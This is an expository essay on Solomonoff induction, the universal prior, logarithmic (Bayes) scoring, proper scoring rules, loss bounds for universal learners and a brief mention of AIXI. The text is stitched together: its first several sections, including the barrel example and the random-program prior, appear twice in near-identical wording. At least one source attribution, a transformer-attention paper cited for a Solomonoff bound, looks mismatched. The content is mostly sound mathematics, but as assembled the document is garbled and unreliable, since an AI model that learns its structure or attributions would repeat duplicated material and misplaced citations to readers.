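# Bayes score, convergence and exploration in universal learners and agents such as AIXI

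## Learning with a preference for simple hypotheses, and the question it raises

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of weighted hypotheses about where its data come from and uses Bayes' rule to update the weights as data arrive. The rule does not determine the initial weights. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a starting point for any data. His method, now called Solomonoff induction, includes every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It combines Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations with William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest. A Bayesian learner with a bias towards simple hypotheses is called Occamian, after Ockham.

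No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, but theorists study it as an ideal because they can prove things about it. The proofs support two rather different accounts of what the learner does.

### Hypotheses, weights and the mixture

The basic task is to predict a sequence one symbol at a time. Here the symbols are bits, so after seeing a string x, the learner reports a probability that the next bit is 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that one can recast classification, regression and other inductive problems as sequence prediction. Yudkowsky (2021), in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, even treats a robot's whole webcam feed as one enormous sequence.

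A hypothesis, written ν, assigns a probability to every finite string of bits. To be a probability measure, it must give the empty string probability 1, and the probability of any string must equal the sum over its two continuations, so ν(x) = ν(x0) + ν(x1). The probability of a 1 after x is then ν(x1)/ν(x). A hypothesis can also be defined by a program that reads the past bits and outputs a probability for the next one. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to each bit of a string gives the probability of the whole string. For instance, the fair-coin hypothesis gives 1/32 to every string of five bits. The process that generates the data is called the true environment and written μ.

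The learner does not know μ. It gives each hypothesis a prior weight w(ν) above zero, with the weights summing to at most 1, and it predicts with the mixture, which is the weighted average of them all:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

The mixture's probability for a 1 after x is ξ(x1)/ξ(x). This equals the average of the hypotheses' own probabilities for a 1 after x, weighted by their posterior weights w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x). Each update multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the observed bit, then rescales all the weights.

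Yudkowsky gives an example that can be worked by hand. Green and white balls are drawn from a barrel under one of three hypotheses. The barrel started with ten of each colour, the colours strictly alternate, or the proportion is unknown. In the last case Laplace's rule of succession applies, so after M white balls and N green ones, the next is white with probability (M+1)/(M+N+2). The prior odds are 3 for Laplace's rule, 2 for ten-and-ten and 1 for alternation. If the first ball is green and the second is white, Laplace's rule gives that sequence probability 1/6, ten-and-ten gives it about 1/4 and alternation gives it 1/2, so the three hypotheses become about equally likely. For the next ball, Laplace's rule and ten-and-ten both give green probability 1/2, while alternation makes green certain. The mixture therefore gives green a probability of about 2/3, which none of the three hypotheses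 gives on its own.

### A prior from random programs

When the list contains everything computable, Solomonoff sets the weights using a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program. In the version that later became standard, the machine reads a tape of input bits from left to right and writes output bits as it goes, never erasing one. If the input tape is filled with fair coin flips, M(x) is the probability that the output starts with x. A random tape begins with a given program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ). M(x) is the sum of these probabilities over all programs whose output starts with x, leaving out any that extend a shorter program already in the sum. Because shorter programs add more to the sum, strings with short programs get most of the probability.

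*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* treats the description of a history as random, rather than the history itself. Regular histories have short descriptions, so they come up often. The paper contrasts this with an older picture of ignorance, in which every history is equally likely. The past would then be no guide to the future, and Hume's worry about induction would remain unanswered.

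M is also a mixture of hypotheses. The first part of the tape specifies a machine and the rest supplies that machine with randomness, so drawing data from M amounts to drawing a hypothesis and then drawing data from it. The weight of a hypothesis ν is the chance that a random tape begins with a description of it. The length in bits of its shortest description is called its description length or Kolmogorov complexity, K(ν). That description alone contributes 2^(−K(ν)) to the weight. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) uses w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)) as the whole weight, and the resulting mixture agrees with M up to a constant factor. This choice of weights is called the universal prior. Under it, a hypothesis whose shortest description is 16 bits long starts with a weight of 1/65,536.

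If 0, 1 and 01 all counted as programs, their weights would sum to 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4, which is more than 1. The usual remedy is a prefix-free code, in which no valid program is the beginning of another. The weights then sum to at most 1.

Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that simplicity matters less here than its reputation suggests. Feeding the machine flips of a biased coin, or bits from many other computable sources, would produce the same class of predictors, although program length would no longer translate so neatly into probability. The guarantees depend instead on the mixture giving each string x a probability of at least w(ν) · ν(x), for every ν. A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue points out that anyone who spreads a finite amount of probability over infinitely many hypotheses must give nearly all of them very little, however complications are counted. I think some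 ordering from simple to complex is unavoidable, and that description length is one choice of ordering, which then determines how large each w(ν) is.

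## Learning with a preference for simple hypotheses, and the question it raises

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about where its data come from, gives each one a weight, and uses Bayes' rule to update the weights as data arrive. The rule does not determine the initial weights, which are called the prior. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for use with any data. It includes every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The method, now called Solomonoff induction, combines Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations with William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest. A Bayesian learner whose prior favours simple hypotheses is called Occamian, after Ockham.

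No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, but theorists study it as an ideal because they can prove results about it. Their proofs support two different accounts of what such a learner is doing.

### Hypotheses, weights and the mixture

The basic task is to predict a sequence one symbol at a time. If the symbols are bits, the learner sees a string x and reports a probability that the next bit is 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that classification, regression and other inductive problems can be recast as sequence prediction. *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021) even treats a robot's entire webcam feed as one long sequence.

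A hypothesis ν assigns a probability to every finite binary string. To be a probability measure, it must give the empty string probability 1, and the probability of any string x must equal the sum of the probabilities of its two continuations, ν(x) = ν(x0) + ν(x1). The probability of a 1 after x is then ν(x1)/ν(x). A hypothesis can also be defined by a program that reads the past bits and outputs a probability for the next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the bits that occurred gives the probability of the whole string. For example, the fair-coin hypothesis gives every five-bit string probability 1/32. The process that generates the data is called the true environment and is written μ.

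The learner does not know μ. It gives each hypothesis a prior weight w(ν) above zero, with the weights summing to at most 1, and it predicts with the mixture, which is the weighted average of them all:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

The mixture ξ assigns probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x) to a 1 after x. This equals the average of the hypotheses' own probabilities for a 1, with each hypothesis ν weighted by its posterior weight, w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x). After each new bit, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the bit, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

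A mixture of hypotheses can make a prediction that none of them makes, as in an example from Yudkowsky. Green and white balls are drawn from a barrel. One hypothesis is that the barrel started with ten of each, and another is that the colours strictly alternate. A third is that the proportion is unknown, in which case Laplace's rule of succession applies: after M white balls and N green ones, the next is white with probability (M+1)/(M+N+2). The prior odds are 3 for Laplace's rule, 2 for ten-and-ten and 1 for alternation. Suppose the first ball is green and the second is white. Laplace's rule gave this sequence a probability of 1/6, ten-and-ten gave it roughly 1/4, and alternation gave it 1/2, so the posterior odds are about equal. For the next ball, Laplace's rule and ten-and-ten both give green a probability of 1/2, while alternation makes green certain. The mixture therefore gives green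 a probability of about 2/3.

### A prior from random programs

When the list contains everything computable, the weights can be set using a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program. The machine reads a tape of input bits from left to right and writes output bits as it goes, never erasing one. If the input tape is filled with fair coin flips, M(x) is the probability that the output starts with x. A random tape begins with a given program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ). M(x) is the sum of these probabilities over all programs whose output starts with x, leaving out any that extend a shorter program already in the sum. Strings with short programs get most of the probability.

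*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* contrasts Solomonoff induction with an older way of representing ignorance, which treats every history as equally likely. The past would then be no guide to the future, and Hume's worry about induction would stand. Solomonoff induction instead treats the description of the history as random. Regular histories have short descriptions, so they come up often.

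M is also a mixture. The first part of the tape specifies a machine and the rest supplies that machine with randomness, so drawing data from M is equivalent to drawing a hypothesis and then drawing data from it. The weight of a hypothesis ν is the chance that a random tape begins with a description of it. The length in bits of its shortest description is called its description length or Kolmogorov complexity, K(ν), and that description alone contributes 2^(−K(ν)) to the weight. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, sets w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), which is the universal prior, and the resulting mixture agrees with M up to a constant factor. A hypothesis that takes 16 bits to write down starts with a weight of about 1/65,536.

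If 0, 1 and 01 all counted as programs, their weights would sum to 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4, which is more than 1. The usual remedy is a prefix-free code, in which no valid program is the beginning of another. The weights then sum to at most 1.

Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that simplicity matters less than its reputation suggests. Feeding the machine flips of a biased coin, or bits from many other computable sources, would produce the same class of predictors, although program length would no longer translate so neatly into probability. The guarantees depend on the mixture giving each string x a probability of at least w(ν) · ν(x), for every hypothesis ν with weight w(ν). A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue points out that anyone who spreads a finite amount of probability over infinitely many hypotheses must give nearly all of them very little, however one counts complications.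 Some ordering from simple to complex is therefore unavoidable. Description length is one such ordering, and it determines how large each weight is.

### What the choice of machine changes

K depends on the universal machine, much as program length depends on the programming language. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other, so it changes each weight by at most a constant factor. That factor can be large, since a 20-bit difference in K changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

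Hutter accepts that predictions for very short sequences can be arbitrary for this reason, and suggests giving the learner our existing scientific knowledge before the data at hand. Sterkenburg is less reassured, because two machines chosen after a sequence is fixed can assign it complexities that differ by any amount. Also, for any two universal learners, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

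A calculation in Yudkowsky's dialogue shows how much a badly chosen machine can delay learning. The machine is rigged so that a 1-bit program always predicts "1" with probability 99%, while Laplace's rule takes 200 bits. The data are half 1s and half 0s. Each 1 roughly doubles the odds of the 1-bit program against Laplace's rule and each 0 divides them by 50, so the odds fall by a factor of 25 every two rounds, and about a hundred bits of data wipe out the head start. For the 1-bit program to stay ahead for a billion rounds, the machine would have to need two billion bits to express a fair coin, so the survival of a false hypothesis depends far more on its rivals having tiny prior weights than on its own weight being large.

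All this assumes weights of 2^(−K). *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* favors counting every description of a hypothesis, including long ones. The drawback is that the effect of changing the machine is no longer limited to a constant factor.

### Why no program can do it

Sterkenburg gives a short form of an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Suppose a program p eventually predicted every computable sequence correctly. We can then build a sequence by running p at each round and writing down a bit to which p gave probability 1/2 or less. This sequence is computable because p is, but p never learns to predict it. So a predictor that succeeds on all computable sequences cannot be computable.

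Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, partly got round this by widening the class of hypotheses to include programs that print a few bits and then run forever without printing more. With these programs included, M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x). M is therefore a semimeasure, a function that satisfies the rules for a probability measure with "at most" in place of "equals". The wider class lets a computer approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ) whenever a new program of length ℓ prints x, so the estimate never falls. A prediction, however, is a ratio of two such values, and estimates of the ratio can rise or fall. These estimates converge, but nobody can tell at any stage whether the latest is better than the one before.

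One can read the leak as the chance that the sequence (or the universe) stops. Sterkenburg objects that one could encode an ending in the sequence like anything else, and he regards semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity. In practice, one can rescale the two next-bit probabilities to sum to 1.

### Learners that act

So far the learner has been a passive predictor, meaning that its reports don't affect the data it receives. An agent, by contrast, sends an action to its environment in each round, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of everything exchanged so far, and a policy is a rule that picks the next action given the history. A hypothesis about the environment is now a program that takes actions as input and returns observations and rewards. Prior weights and Bayes' rule work as before.

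Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an agent that chooses its actions to maximise expected reward under a universal prior over environments. Rathmanner and Hutter present it as optimal induction combined with decision theory. This combination changes the learning problem because an agent's data depend on its actions. An agent that never opens a door, for example, won't see what is behind it. Yudkowsky's dialogue mentions an advantage of this dependence that is familiar in computer science, which is that a learner that can choose its own queries may learn much faster than one that can't.

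### A thousand ones

In the passive case, suppose the first thousand bits are all 1. Has the learner settled on the model "always 1", or is it still only predicting the probability of the next bit as well as it can?

Hutter works through cases like this, with black ravens for the 1s. A learner that treats the data as flips of a coin and spreads its prior evenly over every possible bias predicts by Laplace's rule, so after a thousand 1s it gives the next 1 a probability of 1001/1002. Yet it gives "always 1" a probability of exactly zero, even after a million 1s, because its prior gives every single bias zero probability and Bayes' rule cannot raise a zero. A second learner puts half its prior on a bias of exactly 1 and spreads the other half evenly. After the same thousand 1s, it gives "always 1" a posterior of 1001/1002 and a 0 next a probability of 1/1002², about one in a million. Both learners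 predict another 1 with near certainty, but only the second gives the general law a high probability.

The universal prior behaves more like the prior with the lump, because "always 1" has a very short program and so starts with a decent weight. But so does each rival of the form "n ones, then a 0" when n is simple enough. Such a program must encode n, which takes K(n) bits, and Hutter shows that the probability of a 0 after n ones is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. This probability spikes when n has a short description, so a 0 is more probable after 2^20 ones than after a similar number of ones that has no short description. The probabilities have a finite sum, so high spikes must be rare. Still, some rivals always remain in the mixture and contribute to every prediction.

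Predictive convergence means that the learner's probabilities for the next observation approach the true ones, while identification means that its posterior weight concentrates on the true hypothesis alone. The evenly spread learner achieves convergence without identification, since its forecasts approach certainty even though it gives no weight to the law it would need to identify.

On the convergence reading, an Occamian learner is moving toward a model that predicts well enough, and the question is whether it reaches one. On the score-maximisation reading, the learner tries in every round to maximise its Bayes score, the running total of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what happened, and there is no separate point at which it settles down. Sterkenburg gives a formal counterpart to each reading, reliability for the first and optimality for the second. A learner is reliable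 if its predictions converge, with probability 1, to those of any true environment in its class. It is optimal if, on every sequence, its total logarithmic loss stays within a constant of that of any predictor in a given pool. Reliability requires an assumption about where the data come from, while optimality requires none but only compares the learner with the pool. The mixture over all computable measures has both properties.

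On the convergence reading, the hypotheses are candidate worlds, one of which may be the real one, while on the score reading they are competing forecasters and it hardly matters whether any of them is true. Yudkowsky's dialogue treats these as dual perspectives on the same programs, though one character objects that the map is not the territory. In the example of the thousand ones, the arithmetic is the same on both readings. But someone who holds the convergence reading still wants to know which hypotheses now hold the posterior weight, while someone who holds the score reading only needs a probability for round 1,001.

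## What Bayes score is and how it adds up over rounds

A forecaster's Bayes score for one round is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that happened, and her total score is the sum over rounds. With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits. A forecaster who gave the outcome probability 1/2 scores −1, one who gave it 1/4 scores −2, and one who was certain and right scores 0, the maximum. Higher scores are better. Some writers, including Sterkenburg, flip the sign and call the result log loss, so minimising log loss is the same as maximising Bayes score.

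McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, interprets the bits as information. If a weather forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/4 and then sees rain, she must raise that probability fourfold, to 1, which counts as learning 2 bits. If the day stays dry, she raises the probability of no rain from 3/4 to 1 and learns about 0.415 bits. Her score is minus the number of bits she learns, so a higher score means she learned less from the outcome.

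### Two presses of a button

Yudkowsky's essay *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* describes a light that flashes red, green or blue each time someone presses a button. A forecaster gives green a probability of 60% on the first press, and green flashes. She gives blue 25% on the second press, and blue flashes. Her scores are log₂ 0.60 = −0.737 and log₂ 0.25 = −2, which add up to −2.737 bits.

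She could instead have estimated, before either press, the probability that green would flash and then blue. Her answer would have been 60% × 25% = 15%, and log₂ 0.15 is also −2.737. Her score is the same whether we treat the two presses as two experiments or as one.

A predictor's Bayes scores add up over any number of rounds, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Its total score on a string is therefore the logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole string.

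In the earlier example of a thousand 1s, the learner that spreads its prior evenly over every bias gives the successive 1s probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 1000/1001. The product is 1/1001, so its total score is about −9.97 bits. The learner that puts half its prior on "always 1" gives the whole string a probability slightly above 1/2, so its total score is almost exactly −1 bit. A forecaster who says 50% every round scores −1,000 bits.

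The same logarithm turns the formula for posterior weights, w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x), into addition:

log₂ (posterior weight) = log₂ (prior weight) + (score of ν) − (score of ξ)

In the barrel example, Laplace's rule started with three times the weight of strict alternation, a lead of 1.585 bits. After a green ball and a white one, Laplace's rule had scored log₂ 1/6 = −2.585 and alternation log₂ 1/2 = −1, so their weights were equal. The log of a hypothesis's posterior weight is therefore the log of its prior weight plus its score so far, up to a constant shared by all hypotheses.

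The name "Bayes score" has a second use. In *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score*, Garrabrant scores probabilities for sentences of formal logic. Given a model (a complete assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent with the axioms), each true sentence φ contributes log₂ P(φ), each false one contributes log₂(1 − P(φ)), and the score is a weighted sum over all sentences, with weights that add up to 1. Giving every sentence probability 1/2 scores −1 in every model. Garrabrant picks a prior over models by choosing the probabilities whose lowest score across models is as high as possible. This score involves no rounds or arriving data. It counts a sentence separately from any conjunction containing it, so the sum is not the logarithm of any joint probability. Reporting your actual probabilities still maximises the expected score, for the reason given next.

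### Why an honest report scores best

Some ways of paying forecasters encourage them to misreport their probabilities. *Technical Explanation* describes one in which a player splits a dollar of play money over the three colours and receives, in real money, whatever she bet on the colour that flashes. If red flashes 60% of the time and the other two 20% each, betting in those proportions earns her 44 cents a round on average, while betting the whole dollar on red earns 60 cents. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) describes the same problem for a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). A forecaster minimises her expected penalty by reporting 1 for any event more likely than not and 0 for any event less likely than not.

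A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probabilities she actually holds, and only by doing so. (Some authors call this strictly proper.) The logarithmic rule is proper. With two outcomes, let f be the probability of the first and p the reported probability. The expected score is

f · log p + (1 − f) · log(1 − p)

Its slope in p is, up to a constant factor, f/p − (1 − f)/(1 − p). This is positive when p is below f, zero at p = f and negative when p is above f, so the only maximum is at the true probability. Here are the numbers for an event with probability 60%.

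| Reported probability | Expected score (bits) | Loss compared with reporting 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.000 | 0.029 |
| 60% | −0.971 | 0 |
| 75% | −1.049 | 0.078 |
| 90% | −1.420 | 0.449 |
| 99% | −2.666 | 1.695 |

The expected loss rises only slightly with small errors but sharply with overconfidence. Even a forecaster who states the true probability expects to lose 0.971 bits a round, because the event itself is uncertain. This unavoidable loss is the entropy of the outcome.

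The inequality ln z ≤ z − 1, which is an equality only at z = 1, extends the argument to any number of outcomes. If the true probabilities are q and the reported ones are p, the expected score of p minus that of q, in natural logarithms, is Σ q ln(p/q). This is at most Σ q (p/q − 1), which is at most 0 because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. The two expected scores are equal only if p = q for every outcome.

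The same difference with its sign reversed has a name, relative entropy or Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q‖p) = Σ q · log₂(q/p)

The relative entropy between the true probabilities q and a forecaster's reported probabilities p is the number of bits by which she should expect to score below someone who reports q. It is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q are the same. A total score is the logarithm of a whole string's probability, so the formula also applies to whole strings. The relative entropy between the true distribution over strings of length n and the forecaster's distribution is her expected total shortfall over n rounds, which equals the sum of her expected shortfalls in the individual rounds.

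### Squared error, and what is special about the logarithm

The most popular alternative is the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For each possible outcome, it squares the difference between the reported probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't), then adds up the squares. The rule is also proper, and lower scores are better.

*Technical Explanation* has a simpler version, which pays a dollar minus the squared error on the winning colour alone. This is equivalent to Brier's rule with two colours but is not proper with three, although the essay presents it as proper. If the true probabilities are 30%, 20% and 50%, an honest report earns $0.600 on average, while a report of 35%, 5% and 60% earns $0.613.

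Brier's rule has a different problem. Its totals depend on how we divide up the questions. In an example of McCutcheon's, one forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo. Another gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. Both forecasters treat the cities as independent, and it rains in each city. If we score the cities separately, counting one squared error for each, the first forecaster's penalty is 1/2 and the second's is 109/225, or about 0.484, so the second wins. If we instead score each forecaster once on the four combinations of rain and no rain, the first's penalty is 0.75 and the second's is 190/225, or about 0.844, so the first wins. Under the logarithmic rule, the first scores −2 bits and the second about −1.91 bits with either method.

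The difference also matters in practice. A knockout tournament with 64 competitors has 63 matches and 2^63 possible sets of results. Scoring the whole tournament with the quadratic rule requires the forecaster's probability for every one of those sets. The logarithmic rule requires only the 63 probabilities she gave to the actual winners as the tournament went along.

*Technical Explanation* claims that the logarithm is the only rule that adds up in this way, but additivity alone is not enough to establish this. Additivity requires that Score(ab) = Score(a) + Score(b), where a is the probability of the first outcome and b that of the second given the first. A score that is always zero satisfies this equation. So does the logarithm to any base, though the base only sets the unit. The axiom of choice gives other solutions. It implies that there is a set of real numbers such that every real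 number is a sum of finitely many of them, with rational coefficients, in exactly one way. If we write the logarithm of a probability as such a sum and delete the term for one fixed member of the set, the result still turns products into sums, but it is not a multiple of the logarithm and is discontinuous at every point.

Requiring the score to be continuous excludes these cases and leaves only multiples of the logarithm, but the essay's requirement that the rule be proper is also enough. If a two-outcome rule is proper, then Score(p) − Score(1 − p) must increase with p. This follows from adding two inequalities, one stating that p is the best report when p is true and the other that q is the best report when q is true. Because the score turns products into sums, this difference depends only on the odds p/(1 − p) and turns products of odds into sums as well. An increasing function with that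 property must be a positive multiple of the logarithm. The essay's claim is therefore correct, up to the choice of unit, as long as the score is required both to turn products into sums and to be proper.

Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved in 1966, without requiring scores to add up over rounds, that with three or more outcomes the logarithm is the only differentiable proper rule that depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. McCutcheon gives a short proof. Let f(x) be the score for giving the actual outcome probability x, and let the true probabilities be p₁, p₂ and 1 − p₁ − p₂. For honest reports to be best, the expected score must not improve when the forecaster shifts a little probability from the first outcome to the third, or from the second to the third. Setting both derivatives to zero gives p₁ f′(p₁) = p₂ f′(p₂). This holds for all possible p₁ and p₂, so x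 f′(x) is constant, and f is a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant.

McCutcheon then shows that the theorem holds without assuming differentiability, as long as the score always improves as the probability of the actual outcome rises. The theorem fails for two outcomes, because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so a rule that depends on one in effect depends on both. Squared error is a counterexample, and McCutcheon constructs another that is proper and has jumps.

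McCutcheon's best argument that a score should ignore the probabilities of things that did not happen involves a coin and a die, each of unknown bias. If the coin lands tails, someone rolls the die. Amy and Beatrice both give heads 70%, but Amy thinks the die, if rolled, has a 1/3 chance of landing on six, and Beatrice thinks 1/2. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. The quadratic rule still gives Amy a penalty of 0.14 and Beatrice one of 0.135, and Amy can fairly complain that nothing has happened that bears on their disagreement.

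The economist Reinhard Selten made several objections to the logarithmic rule, which McCutcheon tries to answer. One concerns the infinite penalty for giving probability zero to something that then happens. McCutcheon thinks the penalty is deserved, since such a forecaster would lose any number of bets on the event, and notes that the penalty is only about 40 bits for a probability of one in a trillion. A learner with the universal prior never receives an infinite penalty, because its mixture includes the fair coin, which gives every finite string a positive probability, and so the mixture does too. A single hypothesis can still get a score of minus infinity, as "always 1" does at the first 0, and its weight then falls to zero.

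Selten also objected that the rule is too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, which nobody knows how to estimate. McCutcheon replies that such differences barely affect the average if the event is rare enough. Suppose a tossed coin has a one in 100,000 chance of landing on its edge or getting lost, and a forecaster puts this chance at 10^−50. Her expected loss is about 0.0015 bits a toss. But she loses 166 bits when the event happens, so Selten has a point about any single comparison between forecasters.

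Selten's last objection is that relative entropy is not symmetric. The expected shortfall is 0.189 bits for reporting 1/2 when the true probability is 1/4, but 0.208 bits for reporting 1/4 when it is 1/2. Selten thought it fairer to penalize the two errors equally, as the quadratic rule does. McCutcheon replies by giving each forecaster a second, independent event, whose probability she reports correctly, and scoring her on the two events jointly. The quadratic rule then penalizes the two errors unequally, although neither forecaster has made a new mistake. Under the logarithmic rule, each forecaster's expected shortfall is unchanged.

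### Best in each round and best overall

A few premises are enough to show that a passive predictor that maximises its score in each round can't get a higher total by giving up some score now. In chess, by contrast, a player who takes the most valuable piece she can at every move will often lose the game.

The goal is the expected total score. The total is a sum over rounds, and the term for round t is the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave in that round to what happened.

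Second, the learner's reports don't affect the data. What it reports in round 5 changes neither the chances for rounds 6, 7 and 8 nor what it will know by then. It can also report any probabilities in any round, whatever it reported before. The report in round 5 therefore affects only the fifth term of the sum.

Third, the logarithmic rule is proper, so after any history the learner maximizes the expected value of the next term by reporting its own current probabilities.

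A learner therefore maximizes the expected value of every term by reporting its current probabilities in every round, and no other way of reporting has a higher expected total. A learner that reports 90% when it believes 60% expects to score 0.449 bits less in that round than if it had reported 60%, and it cannot make up the difference in later rounds.

The same conclusion also follows from the additivity of the score. We can treat the whole sequence as one outcome and ask the learner for a single report, a probability for every string of length n. Because the rule is proper, the best report is the learner's own distribution ξ. The predictions ξ implies for each successive round are the same ones the learner would have made round by round.

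Only the second route depends on the logarithm. The first works for any proper scoring rule summed over rounds, including the quadratic one, even if later rounds count for less. So "round by round" and "overall" agree mostly because the learner is passive. With the logarithm, the total is also the log-probability of the data, the same quantity that Bayes' rule uses to update the weights.

The first premise fails if the forecaster cares about something other than her expected total, such as winning a contest. Suppose she is half a bit behind a rival with one round left, the rival will report 50%, and she believes the event has a 60% chance. If she reports 60%, she gains at most 0.263 bits on the rival, which is too little to catch up. If she reports 75%, she gains 0.585 bits when the event happens, so she wins with probability 60%, even though her expected score is lower than if she had reported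 60%. The second premise fails when reports or actions change the data, which matters for agents like AIXI. It also fails if the forecaster has to pick one model at the start and keep to it, since that one choice determines all her reports.

The learner only updates its weights by Bayes' rule and reports the mixture's prediction. These reports maximise expected Bayes score, but the learner doesn't find them by estimating the scores of different probabilities and choosing the best. The expectation uses the learner's own probabilities, which may be wrong.

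In the barrel example, the mixture gave green a probability of about 2/3 after one green ball and one white. If the colours really do alternate, the next ball is certain to be green, and the mixture falls 0.585 bits short of a forecaster who knows this. If green has a 1/2 chance, as the other two hypotheses predict, the expected shortfall is 0.085 bits. Reporting 2/3 is best for a learner that gives each of the three hypotheses a third of its belief, even though it isn't best under any one of them. The expected total shortfall against the true environment μ is the relative entropy between μ and the mixture ξ, and the prior weight of μ limits how large it can get.

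*Proper Scoring Rules* distinguishes honesty from accuracy using two forecasters, Alice and Babur, who predict a long series of independent events. Alice knows the true probability and Babur is mistaken about it. Babur expects his best score from reporting what he believes, but Alice still gets a better score in the long run.

Alice may score lower than Babur in the short run even if she reports the true probability, because an expected score averages over all possible outcomes and a realised score depends only on those that occur. Suppose the true probability is 60%, Alice reports 60% and Babur reports 90%. Babur gains 0.585 bits on Alice whenever the event happens and loses 2 bits whenever it doesn't, so he does better than her in 60% of single rounds. To be ahead after ten rounds, he needs the event to happen at least eight times, which has a probability of about 17%. To be ahead after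 a hundred rounds, he needs it to happen at least 78 times, which has a probability of about one in ten thousand.

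## How much score a universal learner can lose

### The bound

The mixture's probability for a string x is a sum of terms w(ν) · ν(x), one for each hypothesis. None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x)

Taking logarithms of both sides turns these probabilities into total Bayes scores:

(score of ξ) ≥ (score of ν) − log₂ (1/w(ν))

In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter calls the first line dominance and derives nearly all his other results from it. The second line limits how far the learner's score can fall behind a hypothesis's score. For a hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/1024, the limit is 10 bits, whether the game lasts a hundred rounds or ten billion. Under the universal prior, the limit is K(ν) bits.

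This limit also follows from Bayes' rule. Each bit by which a hypothesis outscores the mixture doubles that hypothesis's weight, so a hypothesis that starts with a weight of 1/1024 can outscore the mixture by at most ten bits before its weight reaches 1.

The derivation assumes nothing about where x came from, so the hypothesis ν doesn't have to be true and the sequence doesn't have to be computable. *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, a forum post about a text of Legg's, applies this to a human opponent: if a program could simulate her, she can't beat the universal learner's total log score by more than a constant, even in an uncomputable universe that favours her. The post was written to check Yudkowsky's argument that Solomonoff induction doesn't assume a computable universe and is only meant to match every computable way of forecasting the universe, including hers.

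The post's author found it difficult to prove one step, that random programs printing definite bits amount to a mixture of forecasters who give probabilities. For example, a forecaster who always says 60% corresponds to programs that read random bits from the tape as a number between 0 and 1 and print a 1 if the number is below 0.6.

If the true environment μ is among the hypotheses, averaging the bound over the sequences that μ generates shows that the learner's expected total shortfall against μ is at most log₂ (1/w(μ)) bits. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives both the per-sequence and expected bounds, and divides the expected bound by the number of rounds to show that the expected shortfall per round tends to zero. Proofs of predictive convergence start from this result.

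No tighter bound holds in general. Suppose 1,024 hypotheses have equal weights and each predicts a different string for the first ten bits. Before each bit, half the surviving hypotheses predict a 1 and half predict a 0, so the learner gives each a probability of 1/2. After ten bits, its score is exactly 10 bits worse than that of the one hypothesis that was right.

Hutter shows that the learner's loss can still be limited when no hypothesis in the pool is true. If some hypothesis has an expected total shortfall of at most c bits against the truth, the learner's limit is the limit for that hypothesis plus c. This condition is strict, because the total shortfall of a hypothesis that is slightly wrong in every round will usually exceed any fixed c.

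A learner that spreads its prior evenly over every possible bias of a coin has no constant limit on its shortfall, because it gives each single bias a weight of zero, but the shortfall grows slowly. For a fair coin, Hutter's formula gives about 3.9 bits after a thousand flips and 8.9 after a million. He explains that n flips determine the bias only to within about 1/√n, and writing down a number to that precision takes about ½ log₂ n bits.

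### A machine that makes biased coins

*Frequentist Magic vs. Bayesian Magic* (Dai, 2010) gives an example in which the bound has a practical use. A machine produces coins biased toward heads or tails, and each coin lands on its favored side with probability 0.9. A player sees one toss of each coin, then says which way it is biased and how sure she is. She does not know how the machine chooses the biases.

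She can use a rule that needs no prior. After heads she says "head-biased, 90%", and after tails "tail-biased, 90%". In the long run she will be right about 90% of the time, whether the machine makes only one kind of coin or chooses between the two kinds using the digits of pi. A Bayesian who treats each coin as independent, with a 50% chance of being head-biased and a 50% chance of being tail-biased, gives the same answers.

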